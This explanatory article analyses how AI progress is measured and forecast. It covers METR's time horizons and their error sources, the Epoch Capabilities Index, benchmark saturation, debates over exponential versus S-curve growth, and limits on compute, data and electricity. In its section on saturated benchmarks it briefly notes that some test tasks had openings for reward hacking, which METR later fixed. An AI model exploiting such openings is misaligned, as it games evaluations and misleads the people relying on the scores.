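Models have still improved on the design task. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This evidence isn't enough to support Faisal's conclusion that AI is improving far more slowly at this kind of work than at checkable work. Two points on a verbal scale can't give a rate of improvement, and nobody knows how many doublings of a time horizon the step between them represents. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. There are few such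 tasks, and an expert has to read each answer.

The results support applying the 3.6-month figure only to verifiable tasks, the kind that suits RL best. The research group Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and similarly cautions that work that is harder to verify may not have sped up as much. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed METR's more open-ended tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

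### How far off could the numbers be?

METR's curve treats the human time for each task as exact, though it may come from two or three people or from an expert's guess. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less certain. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%, and if the human times were all too high or all too low by the typical difference between two people, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

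The arithmetic of logarithms explains most of this contrast. Suppose every human time is too short by the same factor $c$. Each model's true horizon is then $c$ times the published one, and on a logarithmic chart

$$\log_2(c \cdot h) = \log_2 c + \log_2 h.$$

Every point moves up by the same distance, so the slope of the line and the doubling time don't change.

METR's measurements of how long tasks take humans probably have two opposite biases. METR discards failed attempts, and people who fail would often have needed longer than those who succeed, so the published times are probably too short. When ErnestScribbler took the failures into account, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. But METR thinks its times are probably too long as a guide to professionals in their own jobs, because its testers lack context. Which bias matters more depends on whether the comparison is with a newcomer or an insider.

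An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because it would change the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which the public data can't rule out. The times for long tasks would then be too short compared with those for short tasks. If the times were right for one-minute tasks but only half the true value for 16-hour ones, with the error growing evenly on a logarithmic scale in between, a doubling time of 131 days would really be about 119, and METR would be understating the pace. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

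Nguyen and Fithian tested a different assumption, that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of human completion time increases. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve and fitted it to 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. The curve predicted held-out results better than METR's approach did. It was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where a task that takes people ten times as long is hardly any harder for AI.

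This makes the horizons of some older models very uncertain. If success barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes, a few extra successes can move the 50% point a long way. This may partly explain why METR measured GPT-4o's horizon at 9.2 minutes with its old evaluation software and 6.0 minutes with the new. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result raises the question of whether each doubling represents the same amount of progress.

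The choice of software affected stronger models too. In METR's comparison on the same tasks, o3's score fell from 94 minutes to 78 with the new software, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Random variation between runs accounts for some of these differences, but o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly better with the old software.

For most purposes, the doubling time is therefore more trustworthy than any single horizon estimate. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 in the current horizon shifts a forecast of when AI will reach a given level by only about four months. The same error matters much more to someone deciding whether to give today's model a particular job.

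### Combining many benchmarks into one score

Time horizons cover a narrow range of work, mainly because timing people is expensive. There are scores from dozens of other benchmarks, but they are hard to combine. A model may score 90% on one test and 20% on another only because the second is harder, and hardly any model has been tested on all of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI maintains, deals with both problems.

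It uses item-response theory, a family of methods from educational testing. Schools face the same difficulty when pupils sit different exams, and the solution is to estimate the ability of the pupils and the difficulty of the exams at the same time. For a model $m$ and a benchmark $b$, the basic equation is

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a_b$ is how sharply scores on it rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should score 50%. A computer searches for the values of $C$, $D$ and $a$ that best reproduce all the known scores together.

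This makes it possible to compare models that have taken different sets of benchmarks. Suppose $a_b$ is always 1, and model A scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one. The log odds of these scores are +1 and −1, so the hard benchmark is 2 units more difficult. Model B has taken only the hard benchmark and scored 73%, which puts it 2 units above model A. The equation predicts that B would score about 95% on the easy benchmark. With hundreds of scores, the links can be checked against each other, and one odd result has less influence.

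METR uses the same kind of method. The main difference, as Nguyen and Fithian explain, is that METR ties difficulty to human time, while Epoch infers it only from how AI systems score. Epoch can therefore use almost any benchmark, even if nobody has timed people on it, but the resulting scale has no natural unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, so the zero point is a convention. The size of a unit is also a convention. This makes a five-point gain on the ECI harder for a manager to interpret than a two-hour horizon.

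The index also gives each model just one number, although models are often uneven. One that is excellent at programming and poor at reading diagrams can get the same score as one that is decent at both. As a ranking of general strength it is still more informative than any single test. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

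### What happens when models run out of test

A benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, which researchers call saturation. FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI, is a recent example. When its hardest level, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated, 14 months after its launch.

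Tier 4 scores are now so close to 100% that even a perfect model could add only 2.4 percentage points. A benchmark is just as uninformative when every model scores close to zero, because it can't show which models are improving. Tier 4 could measure progress well only while scores were in the middle of the range, which lasted about a year.

The ECI converts scores to log odds, which removes the artificial flattening but can't restore the missing information. Near 97.6%, one percentage point changes the log odds more than ten times as much as it does near 50%, so a single faulty question can look like a real difference between models. Such faults are common enough to matter. Many of METR's changes for version 1.1 fixed or removed tasks with confusing instructions, scoring errors or openings for reward hacking.

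Epoch can extend its index by adding harder benchmarks, as long as enough models are tested on both the old and new ones to link them. METR has to find longer tasks and, ideally, time people doing them. Four attempts at each of 50 forty-hour tasks would take 8,000 hours of skilled work, or about four years for one full-time employee. This gives METR a strong incentive to estimate how long the tasks take people instead, but estimates make the longest horizons less certain.

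Models outgrow a task set sooner when their time horizons grow faster. If METR builds a set whose longest tasks are four times as long as the best model's current horizon, and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best model's horizon will match the longest tasks in about seven months.

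## Is the curve exponential, flattening or steepening?

A doubling time summarises growth well only while the growth stays exponential. METR's figure of 3.6 months would overstate growth if time horizons had begun to level off, and understate it if the doubling time were still shrinking. Researchers have argued for both possibilities, sometimes from the same data.

### An inflection point in June 2025?

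Three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania made the case for levelling off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took the 15 AI models that METR had classed as the best of their time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They fitted a logistic curve to the models' 50% horizons:

$$h(d) = \frac{\gamma}{1+e^{-(\delta_1 d+\delta_2)}}$$

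Here $h$ is the horizon, $d$ is the release date and $\gamma$ is the ceiling. The best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out. If that was right, horizons were already gaining fewer minutes per month than before.

Ge and colleagues note that METR's original paper, Kwa, West and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), also considered an S-curve but put the inflection point far in the future. The two results probably differ so much because the teams measure errors differently. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, so an error of four minutes counts as much for GPT-5, where it is 3% of the horizon, as for GPT-4, whose horizon was only about four minutes. Their curve therefore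 depends almost entirely on the last few models, and almost any curve looks straight over such a short stretch.

Ge and colleagues find that their logistic curve fits far better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. If the horizons are in minutes, the square roots of these figures give typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. But they chose their curve to minimise this error, gave it one more parameter than the exponential, and tested it on the same data they had fitted it to. They say that the comparison isn't fair.

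They also offer a reason to expect a plateau. In their account, larger models and more data drove progress until the cost became prohibitive. Reasoning, the practice of training models to work through intermediate steps, then took over with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. They treat a model's horizon as the product of the two:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\bigl(1+\gamma_2\, r(d)\bigr)$$

Base ability $b$ and reasoning ability $r$ are both S-curves that run from 0 to 1, and $r$ counts only for models trained to reason. Suppose that base ability has stopped growing and $\gamma_2$ is 9. As $r$ rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the bracket rises from 1.9 to 5.5 and the horizon almost triples. As $r$ rises from 0.5 to its maximum of 1, the bracket rises from 5.5 to 10 and the horizon almost doubles. Ge and colleagues fitted this equation and estimated that the inflection point was 21 November 2024 for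 base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning ability.

The paper proves a more general result about any number of S-curves multiplied together, with inflection points at regular intervals. The proportional growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. Each S-curve contributes a rate of about 1 long before its inflection point and about 0 long after it. With three S-curves, the total falls from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0, so growth starts exponential, slows step by step and stops. Oddly, the theorem assumes that all the technologies are growing from the start, including those nobody has invented yet. The fitted equation avoids this by including reasoning only once the first reasoning model appears.

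A later version for ICML, a leading machine learning conference, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The aim stated in its abstract is more modest than the title. It is to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, rather than to offer a rigorous forecast.

### The projection against later measurements

Ge and colleagues don't state a ceiling, but their logistic curve implies one, because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. Their inflection point, June 2025, fell between the releases of o3, with a horizon of about 90 minutes according to tdko, and GPT-5, with 137 minutes. The ceiling should therefore be between about 3 and 4.5 hours.

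The simple S-curve was wrong. Within weeks of the paper, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and even the low end of the confidence interval was 5.3 hours. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues measured horizons of up to 27 hours, six to nine times the implied ceiling. Changes in METR's tasks can't explain the gap. Version 1.1 raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and the same increase would put the ceiling at about 7 hours. If experts also estimated that the newest tasks take humans twice as long as they really do, the 27 hours would fall to about 14, still nearly double the adjusted ceiling.

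The two-part equation did better. Its projection stays close to METR's original trend until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. A horizon that starts at GPT-5's 137 minutes and doubles every seven months reaches 6.7 hours by that date. Reasoning would then be roughly halfway up its curve and base ability nearly flat, so the equation allows less than one more doubling, to about 13 hours at most. The measured horizon of 27 hours is about twice that, but the possible error in the human times could account for the difference. METR's 3.6-month doubling time doesn't rule out flattening either, because it summarises many models and might not yet reflect a slowdown that began in the summer.

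The equation's assumption that base ability has little room left to grow has held up worse. Pretraining at OpenAI did look flat for almost three years, as Ge and colleagues supposed, but the company's pretraining loss has been falling much faster since early 2026, so base ability is growing again.

METR's original exponential was also too low. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's horizon gives 10.5 hours in November 2026, well below 27 hours. So the data since February count against flattening, but they don't show that horizons have followed a single exponential since 2019.

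### Why a ceiling is hard to see

A failed forecast of a ceiling doesn't mean that there is no ceiling. The equation for logistic growth shows how long one can remain invisible. If $y$ is the quantity and $K$ is its ceiling,

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = r\,y\left(1-\frac{y}{K}\right)$$

The proportional growth rate is $r(1-y/K)$. At 1% of the ceiling, growth runs at 99% of its full rate, and at 10% of the ceiling it still runs at 90%. At the inflection point the rate has fallen by half. The equation has a convenient solution, because the ratio of the distance covered to the distance remaining grows exponentially all the way:

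$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{y}{K-y} = \frac{1}{y}\frac{dy}{dt}\cdot\frac{K}{K-y} = r$$

Suppose that AI starts at 1% of the ceiling and that growth far below the ceiling is tenfold a year, a doubling time of 3.6 months. The ratio of progress made to progress remaining is then 1 to 99 at the start, 10 to 99 after one year and 100 to 99 after two.

| Year | Logistic curve, share of ceiling | Growth during the year | Exponential from the same start |
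|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | | 1% |
| 1 | 9.2% | 9.2 times | 10% |
| 2 | 50.3% | 5.5 times | 100% |
| 3 | 91.0% | 1.8 times | 1,000% |
| 4 | 99.0% | 1.1 times | 10,000% |

In the first year, the average doubling time is 3.75 months instead of 3.6. Nobody could detect a difference that small with METR's data, because the confidence intervals around its doubling times are several weeks wide. The slowdown becomes noticeable only in the second year, when the average doubling time lengthens to 4.9 months, and by the end of that year AI is already halfway to the ceiling.

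Early data are even less useful for estimating how high the ceiling is. If the ceiling were ten times as high, AI would start at 0.1% of it and grow 9.9-fold in the first year. The two curves would differ by only 8% at the end of that year, and the higher ceiling would delay the halfway point by just one year. People who expect a plateau therefore need some idea of its height, because a curve that must eventually flatten could do so at 30-hour tasks or at 30-year tasks.

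The LessWrong post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) tested this on real results. Moss estimated the models' ability and the tasks' difficulty together and let ability follow one of four curves over time: a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in horizons, two curves that could accelerate, and one with a ceiling. All four fitted the version 1.1 data about equally well, but they gave different dates for when models would reach a 50% horizon of one month of work. The average date was September 2028 for the straight line and November 2027 or January 2028 for the accelerating curves, while the curve with a ceiling almost never reached that horizon.

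METR staff replied that the record goes back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that over the whole period they would expect the straight line and a slightly accelerating curve to fit best. Moss then added the older models, and the four curves still fitted about equally well. One of the accelerating curves could also have bent downwards if that had fitted the data better, but it didn't. The results up to early 2026 therefore showed no sign of slowing, but they couldn't rule out a ceiling just above the best models of the time.

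A logistic curve slows gradually before it levels off, but real growth may slow more abruptly. If the supply of chips or electricity suddenly stopped growing, for example, the curve could bend sharply without any sign of it in earlier test scores.

### The case for steepening

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated. It used four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI);
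- the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon;
- an index of mathematics benchmarks;
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine learning code.

Epoch's researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, $y$ is the score, $t$ is time in years and the other letters are parameters estimated from the data.

| Curve | Formula | Kind of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $a+bt$ | constant pace |
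| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and other models | a jump, a new pace or both |
| Line with an optional break | one line or two segments | at most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | $a+t(b+c\ln t)$ | very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | $a+bt+ct^2$ | steady acceleration |
| Power law | $a+b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p>1$ | acceleration of adjustable strength |
| Exponential | $a+be^{ct}$ | pace multiplies by a constant factor each year |
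| Hyperbolic | $a+b/(t_0-t)$ | infinite at the date $t_0$ |

Epoch took the logarithm of METR's time horizons, so a straight line on that measure means the horizons are growing exponentially. An exponential curve on it would mean that the number of doublings per year was also growing exponentially.

Adding parameters to a curve nearly always lets it fit past data more closely, so Epoch judged the curves on data that hadn't been used to fit them. For METR's horizons, it first fitted every curve to models released up to January 2024 and measured the errors in each curve's predictions for later models. It then added the next model and repeated the process. Epoch had decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each cutoff. It also dropped single models or short stretches of data to see whether the ranking changed. This is a much fairer test than the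 comparison of logistic and exponential curves in Ge and colleagues' paper.

On the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index, progress clearly sped up relative to a single straight line from 2023. Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across the three. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch couldn't settle on a precise growth rate. That leaves open whether progress changed pace once, around the end of 2024, or has been speeding up ever since. On METR's measure, a single change would mean one exponential followed by a steeper one.

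WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a straight line predicted its scores best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Developers' recent reinforcement learning has not focused on these conditions. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, so Epoch might have missed a change in the rate of progress.

The test is good evidence of faster progress up to early 2026, but it can't show how close a plateau might be because none of the eight curves has a ceiling. Epoch's researchers also drew up the list with hindsight. They knew about reasoning models, whereas a forecaster in January 2024 would have had no reason to include a reasoning split.

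The apparent acceleration may also partly reflect a change in the tests. Around the time reasoning models appeared, researchers introduced many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, which such models are good at. If the new tests separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than the old ones did, steady improvement will look like acceleration when models move from the old tests to the new. METR's task set also combines two kinds of test, a group of very short software tasks and a group of much longer ones. If these changes in the tests distorted the results, the three measures that sped up would partly share that distortion and wouldn't independently confirm each other. Both this explanation and Epoch's fit the WeirdML result, and the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish them.

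### A straight line on one scale, an exponential on another

The ECI rises roughly in a straight line for years at a time, while METR's horizons rise exponentially. This looks like a disagreement about the pace of AI, but both can describe the same progress. Suppose an index $C$ rises by $c$ points a year from $C_0$, and the horizon doubles every time the index rises by $k$ points. Then

$$C(t) = C_0+ct, \qquad h(t) = h_0\cdot 2^{ct/k}$$

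If the index rises 12 points a year and every 4 points corresponds to a doubling of time horizons, horizons double every four months. A chart of the index would then show a steady rise while a chart of horizons showed exponential growth, even though both rank the models in the same order.

There are good reasons to doubt that either scale measures capability itself. Test results mainly establish an order. A pupil who gets six questions right is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but not necessarily 50% better. The ECI's units depend on the formula that converts scores into capability, and another reasonable formula would stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others. A minute is a real unit, but measuring capability by the time horizon leads to conclusions that are hard to believe, whether we use minutes or their logarithm. If capability is proportional to the horizon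 in minutes, every doubling adds as much capability as all of AI's earlier history, and the last 3.6 months added at least as much as everything since the first computers. If it is proportional to the logarithm, going from one second to two adds as much capability as going from one working day to two.

The growth rate also changes under other reasonable definitions of the time horizon. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a LessWrong post, defines the horizon as the longest task on which an AI model is more reliable than METR's human testers. This horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. It doubles faster mostly because it is the point where two falling reliability curves cross, one for the AI and one for people. When the curves have nearly the same slope, a small rise in one moves the crossing point a long way.

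Even within METR's own tasks, difficulty doesn't rise evenly with length. Nguyen and Fithian found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

This undermines the overall trend less than it might seem to. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these ability scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.996). METR's trend line therefore seems to track a real property of the models, even if "hours of human work" isn't quite the right name for it. For the strongest models, the different estimation methods give nearly the same results.

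The relation between a task's length and its difficulty could change again for tasks longer than the current ones, which take up to about 30 hours. If 100-hour tasks are barely harder for AI than 30-hour ones, horizons will jump without much improvement in the models. If difficulty rises steeply instead, horizons will flatten even though the models keep improving. Either change in horizons could be mistaken for a turning point in AI progress.

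No one can therefore test whether AI capability is growing exponentially or flattening without first naming the measure. Claims about particular achievements don't have this problem. Whether an AI can complete a given month-long project, and the year it first does so, don't depend on how anyone draws the axis. The choice of scale also affects sudden changes of pace less than gradual ones. Smoothly stretching the scale can turn a gentle curve into a straight line, but it can't remove a sharp corner. Only a scale that itself changes abruptly, such as where one set of tests replaces another, can create or hide a corner.

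None of these scales translates directly into useful work either. METR warns that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. Even if an AI needs human help half as often, its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

### One S-curve after another

Scott Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, accepts that every exponential ends but argues that knowing this doesn't help anyone predict when. A sigmoid is an S-curve. He cites energy forecasters who expected the growth of solar power to level off year after year, while it kept growing at the same rate. The United Nations, similarly, repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off in countries where they kept falling. Alexander ranks Ge and colleagues first among these failed forecasts because the next AI model released didn't fit their curve.

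These examples were chosen because the forecasts failed, so they can't show how often a curve bends when predicted. They do show a common mistake. While a quantity is still rising fast, the data contain little information about the height of its ceiling, so a fitted curve can easily place the ceiling just above the latest data.

A long exponential can also consist of several S-curves in a row. Alexander describes the airspeed record this way. Propeller aircraft improved until they neared their limits, then turbojets took over and improved, and so on through three or four generations of technology. The sequence produces steady exponential growth only if each technology's ceiling is higher than the last by about the same factor and new technologies arrive at regular intervals. If every ceiling is ten times the previous one and a new technology matures each year, the sequence grows tenfold a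 year even though each technology flattens. If one matures only every two years, growth falls to about 3.2-fold a year.

Ge and colleagues see AI in much the same way, with base models as one S-curve and reasoning as the next. They think METR's exponential implicitly assumes that breakthroughs will keep arriving, and they object that nothing guarantees the next one. The airspeed record supports their objection. According to Alexander, it stopped at about 3,500 km/h because governments and companies did not want a faster aircraft enough to fund its development. Physical limits also contributed.

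The disagreement is therefore mostly about what comes after reasoning. The recent improvement in pretraining suggests that the successor needn't be a wholly new idea, since an old method that seems exhausted can start producing gains again. That makes further S-curves more likely than if each one needed a discovery as big as reasoning. But language models have been through only two or three such stages, too few to show that new ones arrive on any schedule. Alexander's default is to assume that a trend nobody understands will last about as long again as it already has. AI progress is partly understood, though, because training compute, chip production and research spending can be measured, and people can estimate the limits of each without fitting a curve to test scores.

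## How long can compute, data and power keep growing?

Developers have kept AI improving partly by using far more computing power every year, but no input can multiply forever. When inputs grow more slowly, models can still improve, but progress should slow unless better methods make up the difference.

### Why equal gains cost more each time

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates pretraining loss to a model's size, its data and its training compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 language models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and arrived at one of the best-known examples:

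$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. The loss can't fall below 1.69, because some words are unpredictable however good the model is. For the team's model Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the other two terms are 0.08 and 0.16, so the loss is about 1.94.

Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations. If developers split a compute budget $C$ optimally between a larger model and more data, the loss's distance above the floor is proportional to $1/C^{0.154}$. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore removes about 30% of the remaining distance. The table starts at a loss 0.25 above the floor, roughly where Chinchilla was, and each step lowers the loss by 0.05.

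| Distance above the floor | Compute, relative to the previous step | Compute, relative to the start | Time needed if compute grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | | 1 | |
| 0.20 | 4.3 times | 4.3 | 0.9 years |
| 0.15 | 6.5 times | 28 | 1.2 years |
| 0.10 | 14 times | 390 | 1.6 years |
| 0.05 | 91 times | 36,000 | 2.8 years |

Even with exponentially growing compute, the loss falls more and more slowly. Capability gains won't necessarily slow too, since a 0.05 drop in loss may add more capability when the loss is already low. This is because the words that stay hard to predict longest may be the ones that take some reasoning.

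Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, concludes from diminishing returns of this kind that AI progress is roughly linear, because capability rises with the logarithm of resources and resources have been rising exponentially. If capability is $a + b\log R$ and resources $R$ multiply by $g$ each year, capability rises by $b\log g$ a year, which stays constant as long as $g$ does. If $g$ fell from 5 to 1.7, progress would be only a third as fast, because $\log 1.7$ is about a third of $\log 5$.

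Nesov expects AI progress to slow some time after 2029–2032, when investment can no longer grow at its current pace and progress has to rely on chips getting cheaper. An improvement that took two and a half years would then take eight. He doesn't expect a plateau, because the price of computing should keep falling much faster than the economy grows. He also thinks people repeatedly mistake continued progress for a plateau because each release is a small step and they expected exponential growth.

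The exponential growth in METR's time horizons doesn't contradict Nesov's argument, since the same progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on another. His argument is weaker where it assumes that methods mostly stay the same, though he allows for an exception if someone finds a large algorithmic improvement or AI crosses some capability threshold.

### Compute, chips and electricity

Epoch AI has estimated that the training compute of frontier models grew by a factor of four to five a year over the long run. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Sevilla et al., 2024), also from Epoch, concludes that a training run of $2\times10^{29}$ operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 used, would probably be feasible by 2030, with electricity as the tightest limit and chips next.

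Nesov's figure is lower. He expects the models of 2028–2030, trained on systems that draw 2 gigawatts, to use perhaps 900 times GPT-4's pretraining compute, which means growth of 2.6 to 3.9 times a year from GPT-4's release in 2023. The two estimates differ by a factor of 11, but at the historical rate 11-fold growth takes about a year and a half. They also differ because Epoch estimated what would be possible, while Nesov estimated what companies are likely to pay for. He thinks growth in pretraining compute will slow after 2028–2030 unless an AI company earns around a trillion dollars a year, and that even then the next large step might take until the mid-2030s.

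The supply of chips has grown more slowly than the largest training runs. Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch's sales data. If that rate continued and the largest run grew fivefold a year, the run's share of capacity would rise by half each year, so a share of 5% would reach 60% in six years. Developers also need chips for experiments and to serve customers, so they would have to slow the growth of training runs well before then. Sevilla and colleagues expected shortages of fast memory and of the advanced packaging that joins it to processors. They still thought manufacturers could supply enough chips by 2030 for a run of about $9\times10^{29}$ operations, several times larger than the run they expected the available power to support.

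Electricity is more of a local problem than a global one. In 2025 Epoch and the Electric Power Research Institute estimated that the power needed for the largest training runs was more than doubling each year and would reach 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. That April, the International Energy Agency projected that data centres worldwide would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 415 in 2024, which is growth of about 15% a year. A 10-gigawatt site running all year would use 88 terawatt-hours, a small part of what the world generates but as much as a medium-sized country uses. Few places can supply that much to one site, and new power lines take years to build. The agency thought grid problems could delay about a fifth of planned data centres. Developers can split a training run between several sites, but then they have to move huge amounts of data between them.

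### Data and better methods

Under the 2022 scaling law, developers should increase training data roughly with the square root of compute, so if compute grows fivefold each year, they need about 2.2 times as much text each year. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would use it up between 2026 and 2032. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens that year. If training sets grew 2.2 times a year from that size, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in a little under four years, around the start of 2028.

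Developers can also get more from the text they have. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small models on combinations of the public training recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. It compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on a fixed text would not fairly compare models trained on different text. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better training recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the compute needed fell about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

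That may understate progress at the frontier, because some methods help only at large scale. Patel and Han used at most $10^{19}$ operations per model, and a frontier run uses more than a million times as many. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the example of mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. In the paper's hypothetical figures, this design saves almost no compute in a run of $10^{20}$ operations but makes a run of $10^{25}$ operations four times as efficient.

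Algorithmic progress depends partly on growing compute. Davidson illustrates this with a company that trains a model with $1\times10^{25}$ operations in 2025 and a better one with $3\times10^{25}$ in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed $10\times10^{25}$ to match the new model, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company had used the new methods with only the 2025 amount of compute, the old methods could have matched the result with $2.5\times10^{25}$, making the gain only 2.5 times.

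In this example, growth in compute and better methods together give the company a tenfold improvement in a year. If its compute stopped growing, the improvement would be 2.5-fold. Since $\log 2.5$ is 40% of $\log 10$, progress on Nesov's logarithmic scale would slow to 40% of its former pace. The company would lose the threefold growth in compute and also part of what looked like algorithmic progress.

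There is no apparent physical limit to how much methods can improve, and some developers are still finding large savings in compute. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download), with about a fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $0.5 million. The company then trained a model with ten times as much compute, for about $4 million, and got a lower loss than any public base model. But Magic compared itself with open models, and leading laboratories may already use similar methods. If so, the result shows how far public methods lag behind and is little evidence of how fast the frontier is moving.

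### The loss records of OpenAI and Anthropic

Two companies recently published records of their pretraining loss over the years, as part of proposals for deciding together when to slow down. OpenAI's record covers 13 models and measures loss on a fixed set of its own code kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki links a loss of about 0.76 with the start of groundbreaking results in mathematics, and expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

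Cotra and Denain estimate that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did during the long, nearly flat stretch before. At the new rate, it takes about five months to go from 0.76 to 0.70, which would take almost three years at the old rate.

The sevenfold speed-up is a rough estimate. The Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR gives a range of about four to ten, depending on how it fits the trend. The old rate was so close to zero that small changes in it change the ratio a lot. If loss had been falling by 0.04 a year before the break instead of 0.022, the speed-up would be fourfold.

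Some of the pattern might also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz passes on a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose a passage has a total loss of 90 over 100 tokens, or 0.90 per token. If a new tokenizer cuts the same passage into 90 longer tokens, an equally good model still has a total loss of 90, but its loss per token is 1.00. The change could have hidden improvement after GPT-4, but it came too early to produce the break in 2026.

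The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that its test set is small. Ord also notes that newer models train with more emphasis on code, which would inflate their results on a test made of code. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that this mattered little for open-weight models, whose losses on code, web pages and other text were strongly correlated.

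Anthropic's record of its models' loss, published on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), is some evidence that the speed-up is real. METR thinks this loss has also fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's, perhaps because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. Because the two companies use different test data, their loss levels aren't comparable, but an error in OpenAI's test set could not have affected Anthropic's curve.

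### Why did OpenAI's loss start falling faster?

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI had fallen behind and then caught up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, which is almost exactly when the curve bends. OpenAI could then train still larger models on computing power it had already built up. The largest training runs take an estimated three to four months, and gw guesses that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, which leaves enough time for another such run. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks it should be the default explanation unless someone finds a better one.

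The size of the fall fits this account. The figure dropped from GPT-4's 0.91 in March 2023 to about 0.76 in 2026, a fall of 0.15 in roughly three and a half years, or 0.04 a year. It would have attracted little attention if it had been spread evenly over that period.

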